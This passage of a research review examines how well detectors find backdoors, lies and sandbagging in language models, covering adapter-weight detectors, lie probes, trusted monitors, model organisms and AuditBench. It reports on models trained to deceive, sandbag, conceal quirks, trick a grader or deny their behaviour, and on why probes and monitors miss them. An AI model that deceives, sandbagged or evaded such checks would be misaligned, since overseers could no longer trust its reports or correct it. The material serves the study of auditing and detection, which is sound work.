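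On a small Llama model, the original statistic did little better than chance, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six adapters score highest, so a meaningless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other. With 19 statistics to choose from, we would expect about two to succeed by luck if they were independent. Lelle also cautions that a perfect score on so few adapters is a weak guarantee.

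At ranks 8 and 32, the statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters, but the threshold from rank 16 no longer worked. It passed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32, because rank affected the score much more than the backdoor did. Lelle's remedy is to read the rank from the adapter's files and use a separate threshold for each rank. That should work for rank, which Africa and colleagues could determine for 91.5% of the adapters in their survey. To do the same for learning rate, an auditor would need to know the learning rate, but only 21% of the adapters came with a detailed training record, which an uploader can falsify.

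*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan et al., 2024) had already found that detection depended on how intensively the backdoored model was trained.

### Two perfect detectors that disagree

The adapter detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues published in February 2026 also had a perfect score, in three model families. Their evidence is stronger than Lelle's in one important way, because they tested the detector on separate adapters, including many more clean ones.

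The two studies mostly found different marks in the weights, though they should have found roughly the same one if backdoors left a mark of their own. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms were among the weakest features, with average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for the share of the total strength in the strongest piece. Lelle got up to 1.000 from norms and only 0.52 to 0.64 from measures of how far one piece dominates, and considers the idea that a backdoor shows up as a dominant direction "decisively rejected". The studies agree on one related measure, as both found that the strength was somewhat less evenly spread over the pieces in poisoned adapters.

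The studies' designs differ enough to explain this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked at one layer and at backdoors that make the model print a fixed word, while Lelle looked at every layer and at backdoors that flip a yes-or-no classification. But if the mark depends on the combination of layer, task and output, a detector trained on one combination may miss another.

The test adapters in the February study also closely resembled those used to train the detector. They had the same two kinds of trigger, the same rank and the same layer, and differed mainly in their random seeds. The clean adapters came from eight named datasets for tasks such as arithmetic and coding. The paper describes the poisoned adapters by trigger and share of poisoned data, but doesn't name the task data they learned from. If they all learned from a single dataset, the detector could have succeeded by recognising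 that dataset. The paper also doesn't report how often each backdoor worked, so it can't show how the detector classifies adapters whose backdoors failed.

One finding does point to the behaviour. In the Llama model, the researchers translated the dominant direction of one matrix into the words it makes more likely. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the word that the backdoor prints ranked about fifth on average, while it never appeared in the top 20 for clean adapters. A learning rate couldn't produce that difference. But when only 1% of the data was poisoned, the word was almost always missing from the top 20 too. The detector, whose input is 20 numbers and no words, still caught those adapters, so it was mostly using something other than this readable trace.

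Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters from the three model families and found that adapters tended to resemble others from the same family but not those from different families, whether or not they were poisoned. The detector therefore needs separate training for each family.

### Years of testing on hidden models

The longest test of backdoor detectors is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how competing teams submitted detectors and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. The 24 rounds of detection covered image recognition, language, reinforcement learning and other areas.

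Hiding the test models mattered because detectors often overfitted the models that teams had used for development, learning peculiarities of those models. The evaluators therefore left the development models out when they analysed what affected accuracy. Detectors also tended not to transfer from one area to another without a lot of extra work.

Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the auditor had reference models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant, much as Lelle found at 7 billion parameters. A slower method, searching for the input that triggers the hidden behaviour, was arguably the most successful in the competition, especially on larger models.

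The evaluators also examined which properties of a model made detectors succeed or fail. For each detector, they trained a *decision tree*, a chain of yes-or-no rules, to imitate its results, then measured how much each property contributed. They did this for 14 detectors from two teams and 288 models in a February 2021 round of image classifiers. Model architecture shifted detection accuracy by about 0.5% on average, and the choice of background images by about 0.9%.

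That is encouraging, because both are part of a model's provenance and neither made much difference. But the analysis included only detectors that had done well, whatever their method, so it provides little evidence about weight analysis in particular. The 288 models are also a tiny sample of the roughly 900 million combinations of settings possible in the round.

The accuracy of the poisoned models mattered more, and the less accurate ones were harder to detect. Reese and colleagues also found that detection varied with how quickly training had converged. If low accuracy means that the trigger worked less reliably, detectors that respond to the behaviour would be expected to struggle with these models. But a weak backdoor usually comes from weaker training, so detectors that respond to the training run would miss it too. The two explanations predict different results only for unusual models,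 such as Lelle's failed backdoors, which were trained on poisoned data but did not show the behaviour.

TrojAI also found the opposite case. A model that nobody has tampered with can learn a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit the shortcut like a planted trigger. The report calls these "natural" Trojans. If the label records whether anyone planted a backdoor, flagging such a model counts as a false positive, even though the detector has found a real weakness. Most of the studies above label models by what went into their training. On those labels, a detector that responded only to behaviour would lose points for every natural Trojan it caught and every failed backdoor it passed as clean, so it wouldn't necessarily get a perfect score.

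## Do lie and sandbagging detectors recognise deception or the model that is speaking?

Lie detectors usually score a single answer, whereas detectors that read weights score a whole model. Scoring single answers is potentially an advantage, because one model can give both honest and dishonest answers, and a detector that separates them can't be relying on how the model was trained, which is the same for both. But researchers have often tested lie detectors on honest and dishonest answers that also differed in other ways, sometimes including which model gave them.

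### How to train a probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model produces at each layer for every *token* (a word or part of a word). The simplest way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations for honest answers from the average for deceptive ones, w = mean(deceptive) − mean(honest). A new answer with activations x then gets the score w·x. Some probes instead use *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model computes from the finished text, so they don't need access to the internals of the model being tested.

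An early success came in 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried probes on *sleeper agents*, models with backdoors that had survived safety training. They built the probes from the difference between yes and no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", so they didn't need examples of the hidden behaviour. The probes' AUROC was above 0.99, according to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026).

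Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) published the *Apollo probe*, which compares a model told to be honest with the same model told to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

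Researchers have since found several ways for a probe to get a high score without detecting deception.

### Telling two honest models apart

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested probes that use text embeddings to detect sandbagging. When the evaluation mixed text from different models, the probes caught 89% of the deceptive texts (95% interval 82% to 94%). When the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, they caught 2% (0% to 8%). Probes also told one model's honest text from another's with high accuracy, because they had learned to recognise the model.

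Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose all the honest examples come from model A and all the deceptive ones from model B. Lying raises the score by 1, but B's writing style raises it by 10. Honest texts from A then average 0, deceptive texts from B average 11, and a threshold of 5.5 separates them well. If A starts to lie, its texts average only 1, and the probe misses nearly all of them. This would explain why the real probes caught almost nothing in the same-model test, rather than about half. The probe would also flag B's honest texts, which average 10, because it is mostly detecting B's style, the equivalent of a class characteristic in firearms examination.

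Lin and colleagues found a different confound in *trusted monitoring*, in which a model that the developers trust reads another model's answers and rates how suspicious they are. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious. The correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66, so correctness accounts for about 44% of the variation in suspicion. A sandbagging test is meant to distinguish a model that gives wrong answers on purpose from a weak model that doesn't know the right ones, but a monitor that rates wrong answers as suspicious will flag both.

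The same researchers had more success with a method that checks whether a model's answers are consistent. *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) explains the method by comparing a sandbagging model to an employee who underperforms to avoid more work. An employee who really lacks a skill tends to get stuck in the same places, while one who is pretending has to decide each time how to look weak, and those decisions are inconsistent. The auditor therefore asks the same question in several wordings, converts the answers into embeddings and measures the average distance between them. In the model-identity study, this caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate.

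The method needs no training examples, so it can't learn to associate one model's style with deception. But it depends on the assumption that real incompetence is consistent, so it might flag a weak model that guesses at random and miss a sandbagger that always gives the same wrong answer.

### Text that gives the behaviour away

Researchers often produce sandbagging by telling a model to do badly on a test. The model's activations then carry traces of that instruction, and a probe can succeed by detecting those traces. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *chain of thought* may include a plan to fail on purpose. In either case, an auditor could find the evidence by reading the text.

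In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026), Boxo, Neelappa and Raval measured how much probes depend on such text when detecting sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. They also trained model organisms that had the behaviour but never mentioned it. On these organisms, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, about chance, compared with 0.89.

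*Activation oracles*, a newer kind of detector, have a similar weakness. They are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) attributes many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle infers which words were near the activation and paraphrases them.

The 0.51 for sandbagging has another possible explanation. Training may have taught the organisms to give wrong answers without representing those answers internally as wrong, in which case there was no deception for a probe to detect.

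### When is a wrong answer a lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they would need to test a deception detector. They are most concerned with *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, while an opossum that plays dead creates a false belief by instinct. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

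It's unclear whether sleeper agents deceive anyone or just produce a conditioned response to the trigger, so the near-perfect scores that probes achieved on them in 2024 don't show that a probe would catch a model that plans its deception. Smith and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by changing what the listener seems to believe and checking whether the behaviour adapts. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

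Role-play makes it harder to label responses as honest or dishonest. In one scenario from a popular honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether the classified documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, along with novelistic descriptions of its own rigid posture and adrenaline. The benchmark would label this response dishonest, although the model was arguably writing fiction on request. In such scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped the character when told it could stop role-playing.

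Gemini behaved differently when a prompt told it that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, and they think the prompt had changed what it believed. If so, the claim was a mistake rather than a lie. They considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

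Taking labels from the chain of thought avoids some of these problems, because a written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as "honest". A detector that only recognises talk of deceiving would score perfectly on these labels, so they don't solve the text problem.

Not every auditor has to settle these questions. A backdoor is dangerous even if the model responds to the trigger automatically, with no intent to deceive, and researchers can confirm that a model organism has a backdoor without knowing what the model believes. The difficulty is greatest for detectors meant to detect deception, because an automatic response may involve none.

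### Thirteen organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the model's intent, but it does require knowing what the model believes. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still believe the sky is blue, may now believe it is green, or may produce the words automatically. If a detector flags this model, it may have found a lie or only traces of the fine-tuning, and if it doesn't, either it missed a lie or there was none to detect. The researchers surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

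The researchers trained 13 model organisms of their own from two recent Qwen models, covering seven types. One type treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another underperforms on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The researchers discarded any answer whose chain of thought didn't clearly show the hidden belief.

The organisms could have memorised that reasoning in training, so the researchers also set tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. For example, when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, the organism that believed its user was a woman wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths sandbaggers reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of unfamiliar questions.

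Each model organism also answered control questions about things it had no reason to hide, such as whether it knew the user's age. Lies and honest answers therefore came from the same model, so a detector couldn't tell them apart by recognising which model was speaking.

Besides the Apollo probe, the researchers tested one that reads the activations at the model's yes or no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" A third detector uses the probabilities the model gives to yes and no on 50 unrelated questions posed after the suspect answer. The table compares lies the researchers prompted with lies they trained into the organisms. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the lies and the honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

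| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers had each set to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary answers. The Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.75, meaning it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. But its threshold was wrong for these models, so its classifications were barely better than guesses. Choosing a better threshold would require labelled lies from the suspect model, which an auditor doesn't have.

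A fourth detector, a language model that read the whole transcript including the chain of thought, reached 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that their procedure favoured this detector, since they had kept only lies that showed in the written reasoning. This bias is hard to avoid, because anyone who verifies a hidden belief has to detect it somehow.

To test whether training caused the lower scores, the researchers also ran the detectors on ordinary models prompted with the instructions behind the gender organisms. These models behaved in roughly the same way as the organisms. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on them too, so both methods seem to have trouble with this style of lying however a model acquires it. The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the organisms.

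More encouragingly, the same study found that all four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, but only on prompted lies. Nobody has shown that the trend holds for lies that models were trained to tell. The 13 organisms learned to imitate answers that came from prompts, so they may resemble prompted liars more closely than a model that started lying for another reason would.

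### Detectors trained on more kinds of lie

If probes are too simple, one could fine-tune a whole language model to detect lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. To identify lies, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. A second language model then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

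Fine-tuning the detector raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor more varied data helped. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw pictures in text characters did well on deliberately bad chess moves, where the model also pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

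In the chess examples, a detector that sees the system prompt could do very well by recognising a threat instead of deception. The prompt in the honest version describes the model as a strong player, while the prompt in the other version includes a threat to shut the model down permanently if its rating goes above 1,200.

Some of the "lies" may not have been lies either. In one setting, the model was given examples in which a star marked the right answer. It then chose a wrong answer that had a star and justified it with plausible reasons about the subject. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the computation that produced the explanation may have had no access to the star's influence. If so, the model made up a reason without hiding the real one, and no amount of training could teach it to report that influence.

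Large models did much better without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about the transcripts. This is a good reason not to dismiss lie detection altogether, but the model could have used the threats and instructions in the transcripts, and an auditor looking for a trained-in behaviour won't have those cues.

### Sandbagging or fine-tuning?

For trained-in behaviour, the question is again whether a detector's result depends on how a model was trained. Haralambiev trained two models to be hostile to users on one topic. One learned only the hostile answers, and the other also learned reasoning that presented the hostility as protecting the user. They behaved almost identically, giving hostile answers to 97% and 95% of questions on that topic. Depending on the layers it used, a probe modelled on the sleeper-agent work flagged the first model 96% to 100% of the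 time and the second only 21% to 67%.

Haralambiev's explanation is that the second model believes its hostility is good, so it has no internal conflict for a probe to detect. That may be right, but the two models also had different training data and rewards, which could have changed more than belief. The probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% to 83% of the time, so the second model looked no more deceptive than an ordinary one. The probe would therefore be little use for showing that a model is honest.

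The opposite error is to flag a harmless model because of its training. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to fail maths problems when told in the prompt that an audit was under way. They trained a probe to distinguish one of these sandbaggers from its base model, then tested it on two models that had similar fine-tuning but didn't sandbag. The probe flagged 99.0% of the answers from one and 99.5% from the other.

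Next they trained a probe to distinguish a sandbagger from a matched control. On that pair it was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.000 and at most 1.5% false positives. On three new pairs from fresh training runs, the AUROC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, where 0.5 is chance. On the first two of these, the probe usually rated the harmless model's answers as more suspicious than the sandbagger's. It had apparently picked up a peculiarity of the two original training runs rather than a general sign of sandbagging.

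More varied training data helped only a little. Soopal and colleagues trained the probe on four of five pairs and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each pair had been tested. They had decided in advance that a pass required an AUROC of at least 0.9 and no more than 10% false positives. The probe passed on one pair, or two when its training included three kinds of harmless model. One of the five "sandbaggers" had barely learned to sandbag, so a failure on that pair may not show a weakness in the probe, but the probe also failed on at least two pairs where the model had learned to sandbag.

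Without a matched control, researchers can't tell whether a detector is responding to deception or to other effects of fine-tuning. Soopal and colleagues report that Agarwal and Agarwal (2026) got a weak signal from a fine-tuned sandbagger, but couldn't say whether it came from the sandbagging or the fine-tuning because they had no matched honest model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a model that had learned to trick the automatic grader during training on coding tasks. The detection method gave its highest scores to prompts that mention automated grading, but nearly all of the model's extra training had involved such prompts. The scores could therefore reflect a hidden tendency to cheat or just the training.

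*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It describes how to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues applied one to two sandbagging models from the auditing game in which Taylor and colleagues' blue team had done badly. With the adapter, these models described themselves as sandbagging more often than models with other unwanted behaviours did. The comparison models had also been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the difference. But neither sandbagging model described what it actually did, and since there were only two, both from the same laboratory, some other feature of their training could still be the cause.

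## Does the way a test model is built decide whether an audit succeeds?

Researchers can instil the same behaviour in models in several ways, then audit each model to see whether an auditing method depends on how its test models were trained. In 2026 two groups did this on a large scale, and both found that the training method made a large difference.

### Five ways to instil a behaviour

The most direct method is to train on *demonstrations*, where researchers fine-tune the model to reproduce an assistant's replies from conversations that show the behaviour. Training on *synthetic documents* is less direct, because these articles and reports only describe the behaviour. For each behaviour in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which evaluators had observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. A model trained on these documents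 shows the behaviour when a prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

*Preference optimisation* trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, to make the first more likely relative to the second. The usual version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *distillation*, a student model learns from the replies of a teacher model that already has the behaviour.

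Researchers usually apply these four methods to a finished model. The fifth, *integrated* training, mixes examples of the behaviour into the data for one of the model's ordinary training stages and runs that stage again. This is probably closest to how a model would develop an unwanted behaviour by accident, but it is expensive and requires the original training data, which most developers don't release.

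### Success rates in AuditBench

AuditBench uses the first two methods. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on demonstrations confessed to their trained behaviour in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents to about 51%. They therefore trained every model a second time, not to confess. One version was supervised training on replies that another language model had rewritten to remove the confession. The other, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and it cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2% respectively. AuditBench has 56 models in total, covering fourteen behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two kinds of training against confession.

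The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned a model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A second language model checked whether any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Since all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the results show how often the agent can identify it, but not how often it would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

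With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which has the model continue many openings written by another AI as plain text with no chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Success also varied widely with how the model was built. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned from documents and had supervised training not to confess, but in only 22.2% when it had learned from demonstrations and had KTO training.

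The text-completion tool did so well because of the document-trained models, on which it succeeded 87% of the time after supervised training and 83% after KTO. On models trained on demonstrations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after KTO. This makes sense because a model trained on documents tends to write more of them when given plain text to continue, so the tool works partly by recovering the training data.

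The same thing happened with a model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When one tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated different users and found the favouritism. A model that had become biased in some other way might not have generated such users.

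Tools that read or change the model's internals also helped on the easiest models. On document-trained models with supervised training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with the same supervised training. With KTO training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained models. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with conversation alone.

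A tool can make an audit less likely to succeed because the agent has a limited budget and may use it up on false leads. For example, one tool pushes the model's activations toward honesty. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. Agents also neglected useful tools, never trying a simple version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Success therefore depends on the auditor as well as the tool and the model.

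If Sheshadri and colleagues had built only the easiest group of test models, they would have concluded that looking inside models helps. They recommend testing tools on many kinds of model because nobody knows which kind is closest to the systems auditors will have to examine.

They also found an artefact in their own training. In an early version of the KTO data, about 11% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so the models learned to finish a reply and then keep writing as the user. This appeared in 2,240 of 11,060 audit transcripts, all but five of them from KTO-trained models. A detector could have recognised most KTO models by this quirk, which was unrelated to any of the 14 behaviours. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

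The models in AuditBench don't all show their behaviour equally strongly. AuditBench leaves open whether some are easier to audit just because their behaviour is more obvious.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with about a billion parameters, to have harmless quirks, and adjusted each model's training until the quirks appeared about equally often. The three quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They instilled each quirk by seven methods. One was integrated DPO, and the other six applied DPO, demonstrations or documents to a finished model, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. With repeats and two base models, this made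 61 models. They then used these models, and some that had the quirk only because of a prompt, as teachers for 96 distilled students.

To measure how strong each quirk was, the researchers gave each model 435 prompts on the relevant subject and counted the replies that showed the quirk. Nearly all the trained models had rates within six percentage points of the integrated model with the same quirk. The quirk almost never appeared on unrelated prompts.

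They then tried to read the quirks from the models' activations, mostly by comparing each model with the clean model it came from. Activation oracles describe activations in words. *Steering* adds the difference between the two models' activations to the quirky model while it writes, to exaggerate whatever training changed. The *logit lens* translates that difference directly into words, and the *Jacobian lens* is a variant that corrects for what later layers do. They also tried sparse autoencoders, but the results were mostly indistinguishable from noise.

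Here are the logit-lens results for the submarine quirk. The score is the average probability that the lens assigned to words related to the quirk.

| Training method | Military replies with submarines | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

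The highest score is twenty times the lowest, although all five models bring up submarines about equally often. In fact the model with the lowest score does it most. (The table omits the document-trained models, which Szablewski and colleagues excluded because their ordinary replies already gave the quirk away.)

No simple correction would fix this, because the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. The most consistent result was that integrated models were among the hardest to read with oracles and steering. Distilled students were even harder to read than most trained models. An investigator using the oracles' descriptions identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in trained models and 16.3% in students distilled from them. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students of DPO-trained models.

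Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student learns from replies in its teacher's usual style, so it wouldn't inherit the unnatural one. If this is right, some of the tools' success on the trained models came from an artefact of the training data.

Chance had little effect on the scores. They barely changed when the researchers reshuffled the training data for the cake models, though these models were already hard to read. Replacing the data made more difference, as submarine models trained on newly generated examples were generally harder to read than the originals.

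The recipe as a whole matters a lot, which is already a problem for auditors, but the study can't show which part is responsible because matching the models' behaviour meant letting other training details vary. The integrated submarine model processed 385,283 training examples, while the one with unmixed DPO processed only 368. Among the Italian-food models, the one with mixed DPO had ten times the learning rate of the one with unmixed DPO. Any of these differences might explain why one model was easier to read than another.

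Two models that show a quirk equally often can still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues compared two such cake models, and one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models from the Lottery, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of the original's general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), so careless training doesn't always make an audit easier.

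Wang and colleagues then built their own models with biases about patients' race, sex and age. Racial bias was easier to see in the models with better medical accuracy, while gender bias was harder to see in the models that were better at conversation. These are only correlations, as the researchers say, but they are a reason not to assume that a more realistic test model is always harder to audit.

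### What narrow training leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) gives the best explanation so far for why some test models are easy to read. The researchers ran 10,000 passages of random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the difference in activations across passages at each of the first five token positions. The averaged differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages were unrelated to it.

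One of the researchers' models had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When they added the activation difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". They also gave the differences to an AI agent that could ask the models before and after fine-tuning five questions. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with fifty questions.

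Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by representing cake no matter what it is reading. To test this, they replaced this constant component of the activations with its value in the original model. As expected, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary text, so the constant representation had been hurting them there. The result for the third model was inconclusive because replacing almost any component disrupted it.

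An auditor may have only the raw model from before chat training to compare against, so the difference between the two models includes everything learned in becoming an assistant. The traces were strong enough that the agent still did about equally well with this comparison. But when Minder and colleagues looked for traces of ordinary chat training, they found few or none. A method that relies on these traces may therefore reveal little about a behaviour that comes from broad training.

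The traces reveal the subject of the training data, but harmless training has a subject too. Models that other researchers had adapted to a specialist field had weaker traces that were still partly detectable. An auditor who reads "cake" from the activations learns that the model was trained on cake, but still has to find out whether its baking advice is good. The agent described the details largely correctly for only 30% of the organisms.

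### Does mixing in other data help?

If the problem is that all the examples share a subject, adding unrelated text should reduce it. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, the agent did no better on average than if it had only named the general topic. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

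Szablewski and colleagues also mixed in equal amounts but kept the behaviour equally strong, and the benefit mostly disappeared. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

The disagreement may arise partly because mixing also weakened the false beliefs that the models in Minder's experiments were supposed to learn. This effect was pronounced in one of the three models and slighter in the others, so it can't explain everything. The amount of training may also matter. Minder and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents about each false belief, while the unmixed document-trained models in the Lottery's main set needed fewer than a thousand. The Lottery's models may therefore have had less overfitting for the extra data to prevent.

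Wang and colleagues found that mixing in general chat data can also add a new artefact, because models pick up the data's formatting. With one such dataset, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The researchers advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason for it. They prefer to train with DPO and then scale down the adapter, which moves the model part of the way back towards the original. In one model with an age bias, scaling the adapter to 80% of its strength left the bias as frequent as before, and scaling it down further weakened the bias. The model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved closer to the original's as the adapter shrank.

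### When there is no clean ancestor

Most of these methods compare the model with a version that lacks the behaviour. Anyone who builds a model organism has such a version, because they started from it. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested activation oracles without such a version.

An activation oracle is an adapter on top of a base model, normally a clean one. The researchers trained one oracle on a model that preferred Italian food, another on a model that had the submarine habit, and a third on a clean model. They tested all three on models with each quirk. The Italian-food oracle was bad at detecting the preference for Italian food but detected submarines about as well as the clean oracle did. The reverse was true of the submarine oracle. This design is convincing because it rules out the possibility that building an oracle on a quirky model makes it worse at everything.

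Their explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present in the activations. It is trained to describe what a particular text is about, and a faint preference for Italian food is present in the activations for every text, so mentioning it never helps. They found a similar effect in larger models that conceal a secret word. An oracle built on one of these models was bad at recovering that model's word, and somewhat worse than a clean oracle at recovering the other models' words.

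Fornasiere and colleagues describe this as the worst case, since their oracles' base models had the full behaviour. An earlier checkpoint, from before the behaviour was fully developed, might be good enough. But some behaviours emerge during the first stage of training or build up gradually over later ones, so there may be no clean version. The problem is less serious for adapters on public hubs, where the base model is usually available, although the base could have the behaviour too.

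### Are model organisms good enough stand-ins?

The Lottery results make it very hard to justify using a tool's success rate on model organisms to estimate how often the tool would find the same behaviour in a model that acquired it during ordinary training. The tools' success depended on the training recipe even when the strength of the behaviour was held nearly fixed, and ordinary training differs from the tested recipes more than most of them differ from each other.

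The rate for ordinary training is probably lower, since integrated models were usually among the hardest to read and chat training left hardly any of the traces that revealed narrow training. This is an extrapolation, because the Lottery's models were tiny, their quirks were harmless, and its integrated method changed only one stage of training. Nobody has a collection of naturally misbehaving models with known behaviours to check it against.

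The main argument for model organisms is that their hidden behaviour is known. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which examines whether a family of training methods makes misalignment better or worse, similarly uses deliberately trained failures because they are clear and controlled. Organisms also allow repetition. Sheshadri and colleagues could run the same audit 16 times, whereas human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. Researchers also needed model organisms to show that construction matters at all. Minder and colleagues, whose results are among the most awkward for the use of model organisms, remain optimistic about it, provided that researchers build harder and more realistic ones.

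How well a model organism stands in for a real threat depends on the threat. Someone who plants a backdoor in an adapter and uploads it is doing what a researcher does to build a model organism, so the two are nearly the same. The match is less close if the attacker uses a recipe that the researchers didn't try. Distillation would be an obvious choice, since it takes few resources and hid the Lottery's quirks well. The match is much weaker for behaviours that nobody intended, such as a tendency to deceive that emerges during training. Verifying that an organism holds its hidden belief doesn't solve this problem, because a real belief can still have an unusual origin.

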